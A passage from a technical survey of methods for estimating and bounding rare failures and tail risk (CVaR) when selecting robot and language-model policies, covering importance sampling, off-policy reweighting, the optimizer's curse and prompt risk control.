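and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed rollouts, divided by the number of all rollouts n. If the test includes a condition ten times too often, each rollout there counts one tenth. On average the estimate equals the true failure rate, provided that t(x) is above zero wherever the policy can fail.

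If the evaluator runs half of A's rollouts on wet floors, each wet rollout has a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. In 100 rollouts, about 25 fail, and the estimate is 25 × 0.04 / 100 = 1%, which is correct. The table gives the typical error for 100 rollouts with different shares of wet floors.

| Wet floors in the test | Chance of seeing no failure | Standard error of the failure rate | Standard error of the 5% CVaR |
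|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (as in deployment) | 37% | 1.0 points | 12 |
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.44 points | 5.2 |
| 50% | practically zero | 0.17 points | 2.1 |
| 100% | practically zero | 0.10 points | 1.2 |

If half the rollouts are on wet floors, the evaluator needs about 1/33 as many rollouts for the same accuracy. The CVaR column uses the same weights in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, where each rollout's shortfall below the cutoff counts in proportion to its weight.

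Given the table, one could also test only on wet floors, which is best if A really never fails elsewhere. In general, if the starting condition determines the outcome, the ideal test contains only conditions that lead to failure, in the same relative proportions as in deployment. Every weight then equals the failure rate, so a single rollout gives the exact answer. Building this test requires already knowing the failure rate, so practical methods approximate it.

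If chance also affects whether a start leads to failure, the best test is less extreme. Uesato and colleagues prove that the error is smallest when t(x) is proportional to d(x) × √f(x), where f(x) is the probability of failure from x. A start that fails half the time should then be ten times as overrepresented, relative to deployment, as one that fails 0.5% of the time, rather than a hundred times.

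### Failures that the altered test seldom reaches

The main danger of importance sampling is a kind of failure the evaluator didn't expect. Suppose A also tips over on every ramp, and ramps occur in 0.5% of rollouts, always on dry floors. A's true failure rate is then 1.5%. An evaluator who believes ramps are safe designs a test in which half the rollouts are on wet floors and only one in 10,000 includes a ramp.

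Ramps appear in 0.5% of ordinary rollouts but only 0.01% of rollouts in this test, so each ramp rollout has a weight of 0.005 / 0.0001 = 50. In 99% of batches of 100 rollouts, no ramp appears, and the estimated failure rate is about 1%, with a standard error of about 0.17 points. The estimated 5% CVaR is about −2, while the true one is −8. In the other 1% of batches, a ramp appears, and that single failure raises the estimated failure rate to about 51%. The estimate is unbiased, since it averages 1.5% over all batches, but almost every evaluator who uses this test will underestimate the failure rate and see a small standard error. An ordinary batch of 100 rollouts would include a ramp 39% of the time.

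The standard protection is to draw part of the test from the ordinary distribution, d(x). If half the rollouts come from it, the test distribution t(x) is at least half of d(x) everywhere, so no weight d(x)/t(x) can exceed 2. For a rare failure, the variance of the estimate is then at most about twice that of an ordinary test of the same size, even if the evaluator guessed badly. An unexpected failure can still be hard to find, since a batch of 100 rollouts would include a ramp only 22% of the time.

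This error biases policy selection toward some candidates. If one policy fails on wet floors and another fails equally often on ramps, a test aimed at wet floors makes the second look safer.

### Learning where a policy fails from its weaker versions

An evaluator often doesn't know which conditions are dangerous. Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor, which estimates the probability of failure from each starting condition. In their example, the simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes after training for about 300,000. Even a test as long as its training would produce only about three falls, too few to learn from.

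They trained the predictor on episodes from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell more often. Training had already recorded each episode's starting pose and outcome, so this required no new rollouts. The predictor takes the starting pose, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the training method had added to the agent's actions. The researchers used the last 200,000 episodes, leaving out the beginning of training, when the agent fell very often.

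The test then works as follows:

1. Draw a starting pose from the ordinary distribution, which costs almost nothing.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predicted chance of a fall, and otherwise draw again. A pose with a predicted risk of 1% has a 10% chance of being kept.
3. Run the agent from each pose kept, until the rollout budget runs out.
4. Divide each fall by √f(x), average over all the runs, and multiply by the average of √f over a large number of ordinary poses.

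A predictor trained on weaker agents overestimates the final agent's risk, but this does little harm. If its probabilities are all ten times too high, the factor of ten cancels in the last step. The predictor only has to identify which poses are riskier than others.

This method needed 15,000 rollouts to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability, while ordinary testing needed 510,000. For a simulated racing car, where a failure was any collision with a wall, the method needed 750 rollouts instead of 11,000.

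Finding a single failure was much faster still. The researchers drew 10,000 poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. The median search took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. The speedup is about 3,100-fold for finding one fall but only 34-fold for estimating the failure rate, because the estimate has to cover every kind of fall in the right proportion. Finding a fall shows that an agent can fail, which helps in repairing it but not in ranking it against others that can also fail.

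### Selecting among 50 humanoid agents

The same paper uses the method to choose among the 50 saved versions of the humanoid agent. In ordinary testing, 36 of them never fell, so an evaluator could only pick among those at random. The 500,000 test episodes must be the total for all 50 versions, or about 10,000 each, because all but two versions fell when Uesato and colleagues ran each one 160,000 times to measure its true failure rate. By the rule of three, 10,000 episodes without a fall rule out only failure rates above about one in 3,300, while 500,000 per version would rule out rates above about one in 167,000.

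With the failure predictor, the evaluator soon saw weak versions fall and could eliminate them. The version it selected failed less than a third as often as one picked at random from the tied group. The researchers consider this figure conservative, partly because they assigned a failure rate of one in 160,000 to the two versions that never fell.

Robustness did not improve steadily during training, and according to the paper, picking the last version, or one of the last few at random, would have been worse than testing all 50. Establishing the true failure rates for this comparison took eight million rollouts and 231 days of processor time, so this kind of check is practical only in a simulator that needs little compute.

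The method depends on weak and strong agents failing in related ways. This is plausible for 50 versions from one training run, but less so for a dozen robots with different designs, where the evaluator would need a separate predictor for each and the predictors might differ in quality. A strong agent can also have a weakness that its earlier versions never showed, for example because they fell before reaching the situation that exposes it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the failures look nothing alike.

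A simpler method in the same paper, rerunning the starts that caused falls during training, can miss failures. In the median case it found a fall after about 10,000 episodes, but it found none for one of the five humanoid agents. That agent had learned to handle those starts, though it could still fall from others.

One safeguard against predictor errors, used for the humanoid, is a design that predicts a higher risk for poses unlike any in its training data, so unfamiliar starts stay in the test. Another suggested safeguard is to run an ordinary test alongside the targeted one and use the ordinary test's result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the number of rollouts.

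### Tail-Influence Sampling

In some simulators and some workflows built from language-model calls, an evaluator can choose more than the starting conditions. They can put the system into any state, take one action and record what happens next. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, from September 2026, uses these single-step queries to estimate CVaR. Bourigault and colleagues study how to divide a fixed number of queries among the possible state-action pairs.

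For a warehouse robot, one pair might be "entering a dry aisle, driving straight on" and another "on a wet floor, turning". The first comes up constantly but always ends the same way, so a few queries are enough. The second is rare but determines how bad the worst runs are. Complete rollouts sample each pair as often as it comes up, so most of the budget goes to the dry aisle.

In the pilot stage, the evaluator queries every pair equally often and builds a rough model of what follows each action. It then uses the model to work backwards from the end of the task, calculating a distribution of total returns and estimating the VaR.

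The evaluator then calculates how far each pilot observation would move the estimated CVaR. An observation that changes the expected shortfall below the VaR moves the CVaR by 1/α times as much. If a pair can occur at several points in a run, the evaluator adds up its effects at all of them. The influence σ of a pair is the standard deviation of this effect over its observations. It is zero when the next step is certain or when the differences between outcomes don't affect the tail.

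**Allocation.** The expected squared error of the CVaR estimate is approximately the sum of σ²/n over all pairs, where n is the number of queries a pair receives. The error is smallest when each pair's share of the queries is proportional to σ, a rule that Jerzy Neyman published for surveys in 1934. Suppose two pairs have influences σ of 1 and 3. Dividing N queries equally gives an error of 1/(N/2) + 9/(N/2) = 20/N, while giving the second pair three quarters of them gives 16/N. The saving is larger when fewer pairs have most of the influence. If only one of ten pairs has any influence, equal division has ten times the error of the best allocation. The method divides a small share of the queries equally, in case the pilot has underestimated a pair's influence.

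**Final estimate.** The evaluator makes the remaining queries in these proportions, discards the pilot data and computes CVaR from the new observations alone.

If a short pilot misses a rare but severe outcome, the pair responsible appears to have no influence and gets very few queries, the same problem as with the ramps. A second version of the method, the protective mixture, therefore averages the influence-based shares with shares based on how often the policy visits each pair. Every pair gets at least half of what either rule alone would give it, so the leading part of the error is at most twice that of the better rule. A pair that gets few queries under both rules still gets few under the mixture.

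### How well the allocation works

CliffWalking is a small grid world in which an agent walks to a goal along the edge of a cliff. Bourigault and colleagues estimated the 10% CVaR over 20 steps in the slippery version, with 149 state-action pairs. At 400 queries per pair, the method's mean squared error was 76% lower than that of complete rollouts with the same total number of steps. It was 41% lower than with dividing queries among the pairs based on estimated visits, and 18% lower than with dividing them to estimate the mean. The method needed 32% to 45% as many queries as complete rollouts to reach the same accuracy.

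It also did better than complete rollouts in all 18 versions of a simulated inventory problem, which differed in how often supply disruptions happened and how much they cost. The researchers chose the 18 versions before running the simulations and reported the results for every one.

The method does badly when there is little to gain from dividing rollouts unequally. In an artificial test where every pair had the same influence, its error was four to five times that of equal division, because it used some rollouts for a pilot and then divided the rest according to chance differences in the pilot results. When one pair in ten had all the influence, its error was about a fifth of equal division's.

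The language-model experiments show why the mixture is necessary. In one, a model answered a multiple-choice question and stated its confidence. It was then prompted, according to a fixed rule, to reconsider, challenge or verify the answer, for up to six calls in total. Each prompt contained only the question, the current answer, the confidence and the instruction, so there were only 91 situations to query. With 400 queries per situation, the unprotected method had a larger error than equal division for two of the six models tested. The mixture's error was 6% to 9% of equal division's, and it was the lowest of all the methods for five of the six models.

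On numerical questions about financial reports, the mixture's error was between 29% and 64% of that of complete rollouts with Phi-4-mini and six-call reviews, but complete rollouts did better with Qwen3-4B and three-call reviews. Qwen3-4B gave nearly the same answer every time on many questions, so it falls in the range where CVaR moves with the mean.

The pilot can help choose the method. Bourigault and colleagues recommend the tail-based mixture if the tail-based and mean-based shares differ by at least 0.21 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, and a similar mixture aimed at the mean otherwise. This rule picked the better design, or a tied one, in 141 of 148 comparisons.

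These budgets are large for a real workflow. At 400 queries for each of 91 situations, a single question takes 36,400 model calls. The researchers drew the answers from response distributions fixed beforehand, so they could check each estimate against an exact value. They left the cost of live calls out of the comparison.

The larger restriction is that the method must query single steps. An evaluator can't put a physical robot in the middle of a fall as often as they like. A language-model agent whose next action depends on its entire conversation almost never returns to the same state, so there is no short list of states to query. Where the method applies, an evaluator can reuse queries about the environment for several candidates, because the result of an action in a given state doesn't depend on which policy chose it. Each candidate still needs its own influence calculation.

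### Rare outputs of a language model

A language model can fail on a prompt it usually handles well, because it chooses its words partly at random. To measure a failure that occurs once in a billion outputs, the evaluator has to change how the model generates text as well as which prompts the test contains. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) sample from a modified copy of the model.

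The copy produces the rare output more often, so importance sampling weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the weight is a product of one ratio per token, and small differences build up. Over 50 tokens, a ratio of 1.1 at each token gives a weight of 117, and a ratio of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.005.

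Let r be the share of the copy's outputs that contain the rare event. For N outputs, the squared relative error of the estimate is on average

(1/N) × [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ],

where D measures how far the copy distorts the relative frequencies of the different outputs that contain the event. Ordinary sampling has no distortion, but r is then the event's own probability. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, a relative error of 10% takes about 100 billion outputs. A copy that produced the event half the time without distortion would need 100.

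The two terms conflict. The easiest way to increase r is to make the copy repeat one typical example of the event, which leaves the other ways the event could happen almost unsampled. Yang and colleagues therefore adjust the copy step by step, rewarding it for approaching the event and penalizing it for departing from the original model. They strengthen the penalty when the observed weights become too uneven. After 300 steps they freeze the copy, draw new outputs from it and compute the weighted estimate.

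Tests of the method covered 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a version of Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. Such events are harmless, but their probabilities can be checked. At every position in an ordinary output, the model assigns a probability to every token, including the ones it doesn't choose. Adding up the target token's probabilities over many outputs gives an accurate reference value even if the token never appears.

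The table gives the number of outputs needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability, for events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million.

| Model and output length | Modified copy | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million |
| GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million |
| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 1,445 | 135 million |

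These counts leave out the 38,400 outputs used to make the copy for each event. With this step included, the average reduction in computing time on GPT-2 Small was still more than 800-fold for events in this range. Across 80 test settings with probabilities from one in a billion to one in 10 million, the median reduction was about 5,700-fold.

The savings were smaller for more complicated events. When three given tokens had to appear in any order, the largest saving in computing time was 11-fold. For combinations with probabilities of about one in 10,000 or more, making the copy took more computing time than it saved, so ordinary sampling was faster. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* deals with these more common events. Yang and colleagues say it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing for harmful outputs with probabilities near one in 10,000,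 but requires examples of the behavior to start from.

If each of two estimates can be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the evaluator can be confident which model fails less often only when the estimates differ by a factor of more than 100. Detecting a smaller difference takes more outputs. The method can still distinguish a model that fails once in a million outputs from one that fails once in a billion, which ordinary testing can't do at any realistic budget.

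The method can still miss failures, and the usual diagnostics may not reveal this, because the observed weights can look even when the copy never produces the neglected outputs. For one token with a probability of about one in ten billion, the estimates were scattered and consistently too low. Yet by mean squared error, the method improved on ordinary sampling more for this token than for any other event. Mean squared error barely penalizes underestimates, since an estimate of zero is off by only 100% of the true value, while one that is 100 times too high is off by 9,900%. The paper therefore measures errors in factors of ten and treats an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

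Nobody has a comparable reference value for the failures that matter in deployment, such as an agent deleting important data. It is also unknown whether the reduction in rollouts holds for much larger models and for outputs of thousands of tokens, where the weights have many more factors. An evaluator needs access to each candidate's parameters, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. Each estimate applies to one prompt, so the evaluator has to repeat it over a sample of prompts to describe a deployment.

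### Extrapolating from milder failures

Another way to estimate rare failures is to measure moderately rare ones and extend the trend. According to extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample, for many distributions the share of results beyond a far threshold falls off in one of a few standard shapes. The evaluator fits a curve with one of these shapes to the worst observed returns and uses it to estimate the probability of a worse one.

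Suppose that in 1,000 rollouts of a robot, 100 return less than 0, 50 less than −5 and 25 less than −10. The count halves with each further drop of 5 points. If this pattern continues, the chance of a return below −50 is 0.1 / 2¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, so 1,000 rollouts would probably not include one.

This method's weakness is that different curves can fit the same data. A somewhat heavier tail, also one of the standard shapes, predicts 50 returns below −5 and about 28 below −10. The difference between 25 and 28 could easily be due to chance. But this curve puts the probability of a return below −50 at about 0.14%, 15 times the earlier estimate. More rollouts would narrow the choice of curve, but the estimate always depends on an assumption about unobserved returns.

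Extrapolation also requires severe failures to be worse versions of mild ones. This may be true of a robot that often brushes against shelves and sometimes hits them hard. Policy A has no mild failures, so its ordinary runs provide no information about its severe ones.

Jones and colleagues' forecasts for language models avoid this problem because they give each query a graded score, the estimated probability of harmful behavior, even when no failure occurs. Yang and colleagues note that these forecasts measure how risk grows with the number of queries, while their own method measures how often a model fails on a single prompt. Importance sampling could combine the two by estimating the small probabilities that the forecast extrapolates from.

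A graded score can also guide a search for rare outputs, but the search may fail to reach them. Yang and colleagues tested a method that makes local changes to outputs and favors high scores. It was accurate for moderately frequent events, but it never found events with a probability below about one in 100,000, even with 1.38 times the computing budget of their own method.

### Reweighting logged rollouts

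An evaluator who has records from another policy may be able to estimate a candidate's tail without running the candidate. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) covers tasks with a single decision, such as choosing one treatment for a patient. Each logged result gets a weight equal to the candidate's probability of choosing the logged action, divided by the logging policy's probability of choosing it. The weighted results estimate the candidate's whole return distribution, and the evaluator can compute any criterion from that estimate.

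For tasks with many steps, the weight of a rollout is the product of these ratios over all its steps. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, estimate the share of the candidate's returns at or below any value v as

(1/n) × sum of the weights of the logged rollouts that returned v or less.

For a large log, the largest error in this share is on the order of √(W/n), where W is the average squared weight. A criterion such as CVaR can magnify the error. If returns span a range of B points, an error of ε in the shares changes the CVaR by at most Bε/α. The two results together give the bound

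error of CVaR ≲ (B/α) × √(W/n),

up to a constant that depends on the required confidence. For a given tail level, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the dependence on W and n by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The 1/α is pessimistic for ordinary rollouts, where every weight is 1 and the bounds on the error grow only as 1/√α.

The average squared weight can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose the candidate always takes one particular action at each step, and the logging policy takes the same action 90% of the time. Any logged rollout that includes even one different action has a weight of zero.

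| Steps per rollout | Average squared weight | Logged rollouts worth 100 ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 290 |
| 20 | 8.2 | 820 |
| 50 | 194 | 19,400 |
| 100 | 37,600 | 3.8 million |

A learned model of the environment can reduce this problem. Huang and colleagues' doubly robust estimator uses the model's predictions as a baseline and applies the weights only to correct the model's errors. Its estimates of the return shares stay unbiased even when the model is wrong, and they vary less when the model is nearly right. In a cliff-walking task and a simulator of diabetes treatment, both with 200 steps, the estimator was more accurate than plain reweighting in every case they studied. With very little data, the model alone was sometimes more accurate than either.

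Logged data are useful for policy selection because the same log can be used to evaluate every candidate. But the log only covers what the logging policy did. If the old controller always avoided wet floors, the log contains no rollouts on wet floors, and reweighting can't make up for their absence. The estimate is also most accurate for the candidate that behaves most like the old controller, while the estimate for an unusual candidate may depend on a few heavily weighted rollouts.

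The factor B/α also shows how accurate a simulator has to be for its tail estimates to be reliable. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) derives upper and lower limits on a policy's CVaR from a simplified, faster model, given a measure of how far the two models differ. It uses the limits to discard options that can't be the best, and reports large savings in computing time with little loss in performance. The limits are useful only if the difference is small. For returns between −50 and 10 and α = 5%, a simulator that assigns the wrong return to 1% of episodes can put the CVaR off by 12 points. A simulator of A's warehouse that left out wet floors would make this error, estimating a CVaR of 10 instead of −2.

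## Choosing a winner from uncertain tail estimates

Targeted tests reduce the error in each candidate's tail estimate, but picking the candidate with the highest estimate introduces another error. When there are many candidates, that one often got lucky in the test. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, is far stronger for tail criteria than for the mean.

### The optimizer's curse in the tail

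Suppose an evaluator runs 50 candidates 100 times each, all exactly like A. Each has a 37% chance of showing no failures, so about 18 of them show none. Those 18 tie for the highest estimated 5% CVaR, so the winner is one of them, with an estimate of 10 and a true CVaR of −2. An evaluator who picks the best of 50 makes this 12-point error practically every time, compared with 37% of the time for one who tests a single policy. The winner's observed mean is too high by only 0.6 points.

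Extra candidates also make it harder for a safe policy to win. The table shows how often B loses on estimated 5% CVaR, first to one copy and then to the best of 49 copies of A.

| Rollouts of each candidate | B loses to one copy of A | B loses to the best of 49 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | practically always |
| 300 | 4.9% | 91% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

A test of 300 rollouts is long enough to compare B with one copy of A, but almost worthless when there are 49.

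*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of this error, which it traces to work by Harrison and March in 1984 and by Smith and Winkler in 2006. If the candidates' true values and the test errors are both normally distributed, the winner's score is too high on average by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores across candidates, h² is the share of σ² that comes from true differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.25 for K = 50.

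Suppose the true CVaRs of 50 candidates have a standard deviation of 3 points and each estimate has a standard error of 12, as A's does after 100 rollouts. Then σ is 12.4 and h² is about 6%. On average, the winner's estimate is 27.8 points above the candidates' mean CVaR, but its true CVaR is only 1.6 points above. Choosing by the tail estimate with 100 rollouts each is therefore little better than choosing at random. If we instead chose by estimated mean return, with the same true spread and a standard error of 0.6, the winner would appear 6.9 points better than average and would really be 6.6 points better.

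The evaluator can use the same formula to correct the winner's reported score, by multiplying its apparent lead over the average candidate by h². The correction doesn't help choose the winner, because shrinking every lead by the same factor leaves the order unchanged.

A pass mark produces the same bias even with a single candidate. Suppose a new policy is truly one standard error worse than the current one, and the developers adopt it only if it tests better. It passes about 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured improvement is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average.

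### A selection procedure

A procedure that allows for the curse has five steps.

1. Before the test, fix the criterion, the tail level α, the worst value the owner will accept and the permitted chance of error δ, for example 5%.
2. Run all K candidates and compute a confidence bound on each one's criterion, with a permitted error of δ/K for each bound.
3. Discard every candidate whose bound misses the accepted value.
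4. Choose the candidate with the highest average return among the rest.
5. Run the winner again, and report its mean and its tail from the new rollouts only.

Dividing δ by K in the second step is the Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one of the K bounds is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so allowing each a chance of δ/K keeps the total at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the bounds are then correct at once, so the winner's bound is valid however the evaluator chose the winner.

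The number of rollouts needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. For a policy with n clean rollouts, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n for one candidate to about 6.9/n for 50, so reaching the same bound takes 2.3 times as many rollouts. *StepCOPS* (2026), a method for choosing among language-model policies, shows the same slow growth. Its guarantee for a policy's 10% quantile is based on one of the lowest observed returns, and how low depends on the number of rollouts and candidates. That return ranks at least 5% of the way up from the bottom in every test of more than 248 rollouts with 20 candidates, 344 with 100, and 427 with 500. Tests with only tens of rollouts are too small for a useful 10% tail guarantee with this many candidates.

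Suppose the owner of 50 candidates will accept a ruin probability of at most 0.5%. To pass, each candidate must complete about 1,380 rollouts without a failure. A copy of A has practically no chance of doing so, but even a policy that fails once in 1,000 rollouts, a fifth of the allowed rate, has only a 25% chance. With 3,000 rollouts each, a candidate can pass with up to four failures, and the better policy's chance rises to about 82%. The evaluator should therefore run enough rollouts for good policies to pass as well as for bad ones to fail.

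The fourth step uses the mean because the earlier steps have already filtered the candidates by their tails. An evaluator could instead pick the candidate with the best tail bound, but that usually gives up more average return. In the *StepCOPS* experiments, a version that treated the tail as a constraint recovered 70.5% of the mean return lost by choosing the highest guaranteed tail, while keeping 86.7% of the improvement in the 10% quantile.

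The fifth step is necessary even though the winner's bound is valid, because the evaluator chose the winner using its observed mean and tail. The new rollouts also have to remain a single check. Suppose the evaluator runs one of the 18 clean copies of A 100 more times. The copy fails at least once in 63% of such checks. If the evaluator repeats the check on other clean copies until one passes, this takes fewer than three attempts on average. The policy that passes has 200 clean rollouts and the same 1% failure rate as all the others.

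The new rollouts should also be real runs. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a fitted model is accurate and calibrated, the historical treatments were assigned at random, and the analyst splits the sample, yet the treatment that the model ranks best achieves nothing in reality. That treatment lies where data are sparse, so choosing it means relying on the model where its predictions are worst. Scoring candidates with a simulator or a learned predictor carries the same risk, and a second set of simulated runs would repeat the error.

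### Prompt Risk Control

Prompt Risk Control, an early version of this procedure, filters a language model's prompts (its instructions and sample exchanges). Zollo and colleagues tested it on language models that are now several generations old, but it needs only the outputs, so it works with any model.

To compute the bounds, the evaluator sorts a candidate's observed scores and draws a band around them that, with the required confidence, contains the true quantile function (the curve of all the candidate's quantiles). The pessimistic edge of the band bounds the VaR at any level, and the average of that edge over the tail bounds the CVaR. Because the band covers every quantile at once, the evaluator can compute several measures from it without another correction.

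How tightly a confidence band bounds the tail depends on its shape. The simplest band, based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, allows the same error everywhere. With 3,500 scores for each of 20 candidates, that error is about 2.9 percentage points, so the evaluator would bound the 92.5% quantile of toxicity by the observed 95.4% quantile. With 100 rollouts of one policy, the error is about 12 points, so the worst 5% of outcomes could consist entirely of the worst possible return. The band excludes this only after about 600 rollouts, while a bound designed for the end of the distribution, such as the rule of three, excludes it after 59 rollouts in which that return never occurs. Zollo and colleagues mostly use Berk–Jones bands, which are narrower near the ends.

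In the chat experiment, the evaluator compared 20 prompts on 3,500 user queries. At least 92.5% of replies had to meet the toxicity limit from the earlier chatbot example. A second model scored the helpfulness of each reply. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness broke the toxicity limit on new queries, while the most helpful prompt that passed the filter stayed within it. Both prompts told the model to be a helpful chatbot and differed in one sentence. With the first prompt, the reply at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity gave advice on sabotaging a roller coaster. With the second, the model refused that request, and the reply at the same percentile was a harmless definition of a honky-tonk.

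This experiment capped a quantile, so it did not account for how bad the remaining 7.5% of replies were. The same band would have given a CVaR bound.

The other two experiments tested tail selection less directly. The code-generation experiment assessed only one prompt, so it involved no selection. It used 500 programming problems to bound the average failure rate, counting a problem as solved if at least one of ten programs passed every test. The experiment on summarizing patients' questions used the Gini coefficient as its criterion, which measures how unevenly errors fall across questions. Requiring a more even spread meant choosing a different prompt from the one with the best average quality.

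The researchers also tried to extend the guarantee to queries unlike those in the test. They had about 40,000 scored queries from ordinary use and about 39,000 unscored ones from people trying to provoke harmful replies. The ordinary queries gave an upper bound of 0.00078 on median toxicity, but the median on the hostile queries was 0.00083. Reweighting the ordinary queries to resemble the hostile ones raised the bound to 0.0154, which held but was about 19 times the true median.

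### What later work changed

A model did the scoring in the chat experiment, so if it misjudged toxicity, the guarantee applies to the wrong quantity. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen et al., 2025) uses human ratings to correct for this. The model produces several replies to each prompt, and an automatic scorer discards those it scores above a threshold. The developers collect human ratings of the replies for a sample of prompts and record the worst rating among the replies that remain. They then choose the loosest threshold for which the CVaR of these worst ratings stays within a limit, after allowing for sampling error. If no reply to a prompt remains, the model declines to answer.

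The candidates here are versions of one system with stricter or looser thresholds, so their order of risk is known in advance. The evaluator can start with the strictest version and loosen the threshold until the risk bound reaches the limit, without correcting for the number of thresholds tried. Choosing among a dozen robots from different training runs still requires the correction, because they have no such order.

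Chen and colleagues' main bound is the estimated CVaR plus a multiple of its estimated standard error. They describe the framework as giving finite-sample guarantees, but their theorem for this bound holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit, and it assumes a continuous distribution. This matters when failures are rare, because after 100 clean rollouts of A the estimated standard error is zero, and a bound of this kind would put A's CVaR at exactly 10. Their more conservative bounds, built from bands like those in Prompt Risk Control, avoid this problem.

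Prompt Risk Control uses the same queries for the bounds and for the average scores. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead choose a policy on one set of cases, freeze it, and test whether it qualifies on a separate set. Their example policy combines an agent that audits hospital records with a rule that sends the agent's answer to a clinician when its stated confidence is below a threshold.

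They split 750 cases into two halves. They use the first half to find the threshold that requires the least human review while meeting a reliability target. They then freeze the policy and test it on the second half, where a lower confidence bound on its reliability has to reach the target. If the bound falls short, they report the policy as unqualified, and any change to the policy requires a new set of cases.

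Thresholds that just meet the target on the first half tend to fail on the second because of the optimizer's curse. The researchers therefore require a five-percentage-point margin during selection, so for a target of 76%, a policy must reach 81% on the first half. With 375 cases, a 95% lower bound is at most about 3.3 points below the observed rate, so the margin covers sampling error and leaves a little extra to offset the curse.

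Two of the 16 systems were almost equally accurate when working alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at the 76% target, the first needed humans to review 39.2% of cases and the second needed them to review 29.6%. These figures assume that reviewers resolve 90% of the cases sent to them.

The case study counts only success or failure. The framework allows an additional limit on CVaR or on the probability of a severe event, but 375 cases can't support a strict limit. Even if none of the cases ended in a severe error, the upper bound on the frequency of severe errors would be 0.8%.

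Each qualification test also covers only one system. If 16 systems all fell just short of a target and their results were independent, there would be about a 56% chance that at least one would pass a test at 95% confidence. Testing them on the same cases reduces this chance, but a company that tests many systems and deploys the best still has to correct for the number tested.

In some tests, the evaluator never learns how certain rollouts would have ended. An operator may stop a robot that seems about to hit a shelf, or a bank may have no repayment record for applicants it rejected. Suppose a robot will be deployed without an operator, but during testing an operator stops 2% of its runs. If all the other runs return 10 and the lowest possible return is −50, the robot's 5% CVaR without the operator could be anywhere from −14 to 10. More runs under the same operator wouldn't narrow that range.

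In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) calculates such ranges for tasks with two possible outcomes. The evaluator has to state how much the odds of a bad outcome can differ between observed and hidden cases that look alike. If half the observed cases end badly and the odds may differ by a factor of two, the rate among similar hidden cases lies between one third and two thirds. The method turns this into a range for CVaR, widens it for sampling error, and makes the ranges hold for all candidates at once. It ranks one candidate above another only if their ranges don't overlap.

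In simulations, raising the number of cases from 1,000 to 100,000 reduced the average width of the final range from 0.614 to 0.147 on a scale from 0 to 1. The part of that width due to hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095.

Missing outcomes can also reverse a ranking. Mansouri compared three models that predict loan defaults, using 390,644 applications, of which 53,367 had a known result. A model trained to give defaults extra weight had the best 5% CVaR on the known loans but the worst when estimated over all applicants, at −0.813 against −0.733 for the best model (losses are negative returns). The estimate for all applicants assumes that rejected applicants would have repaid like accepted ones with similar records. It also extrapolates to 180,903 applicants with low credit scores, none of whom received a loan.

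In a test with known outcomes, Mansouri hid about 55% of the results. A method that ignored the difference between hidden and observed cases declared a winner in all 120 comparisons and was wrong in 16. At the 5% tail level, ranges that allowed for the true size of the difference identified a winner in 37 of 60 comparisons, all correctly, and left the other 23 undecided. When the hidden outcomes are actually unknown, the evaluator has to use outside knowledge to justify the assumed size of the difference.

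### What the bounds cannot do

None of these bounds can distinguish A from B when both have short, clean records. After 100 clean rollouts, the lower bound on A's 5% CVaR is about −25 if no return can be below −50. Under the same conditions, B's bound is about −26 because the ordinary returns in its tail are 8 instead of 10, so A is still chosen.

Correcting for three candidates lowers the bounds to about −38.1 for A, −38.5 for B and −40.1 for C, which doesn't change their order. With 50 candidates, the upper bound on the failure rate exceeds 5%, so they all tie with a CVaR bound of −50.

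If A fails once in its 100 rollouts, its bound drops to about −46 and B wins. That is also when B wins on the plain estimate. When both policies get the same number of rollouts, ranking by the bound therefore picks the wrong policy in the same 37% of batches as ranking by the estimate. The bound does show that neither policy's tail is well established, which the estimate of 10 does not.

Ranking by bounds instead of plain estimates can change the order when the policies are tested on different numbers of rollouts. If B has 1,000 clean rollouts and A has 100, B's bound is about 4.5 and A's is still −25, so B ranks higher, although the plain estimate would favor A.

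### Dividing the rollouts among candidates

Best-arm identification methods decide during the test how many rollouts each candidate gets and when the evidence is sufficient. Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja (2020), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures*, study the fixed-confidence version for CVaR, with δ as the permitted chance of error. They first prove how many rollouts any such method needs on average:

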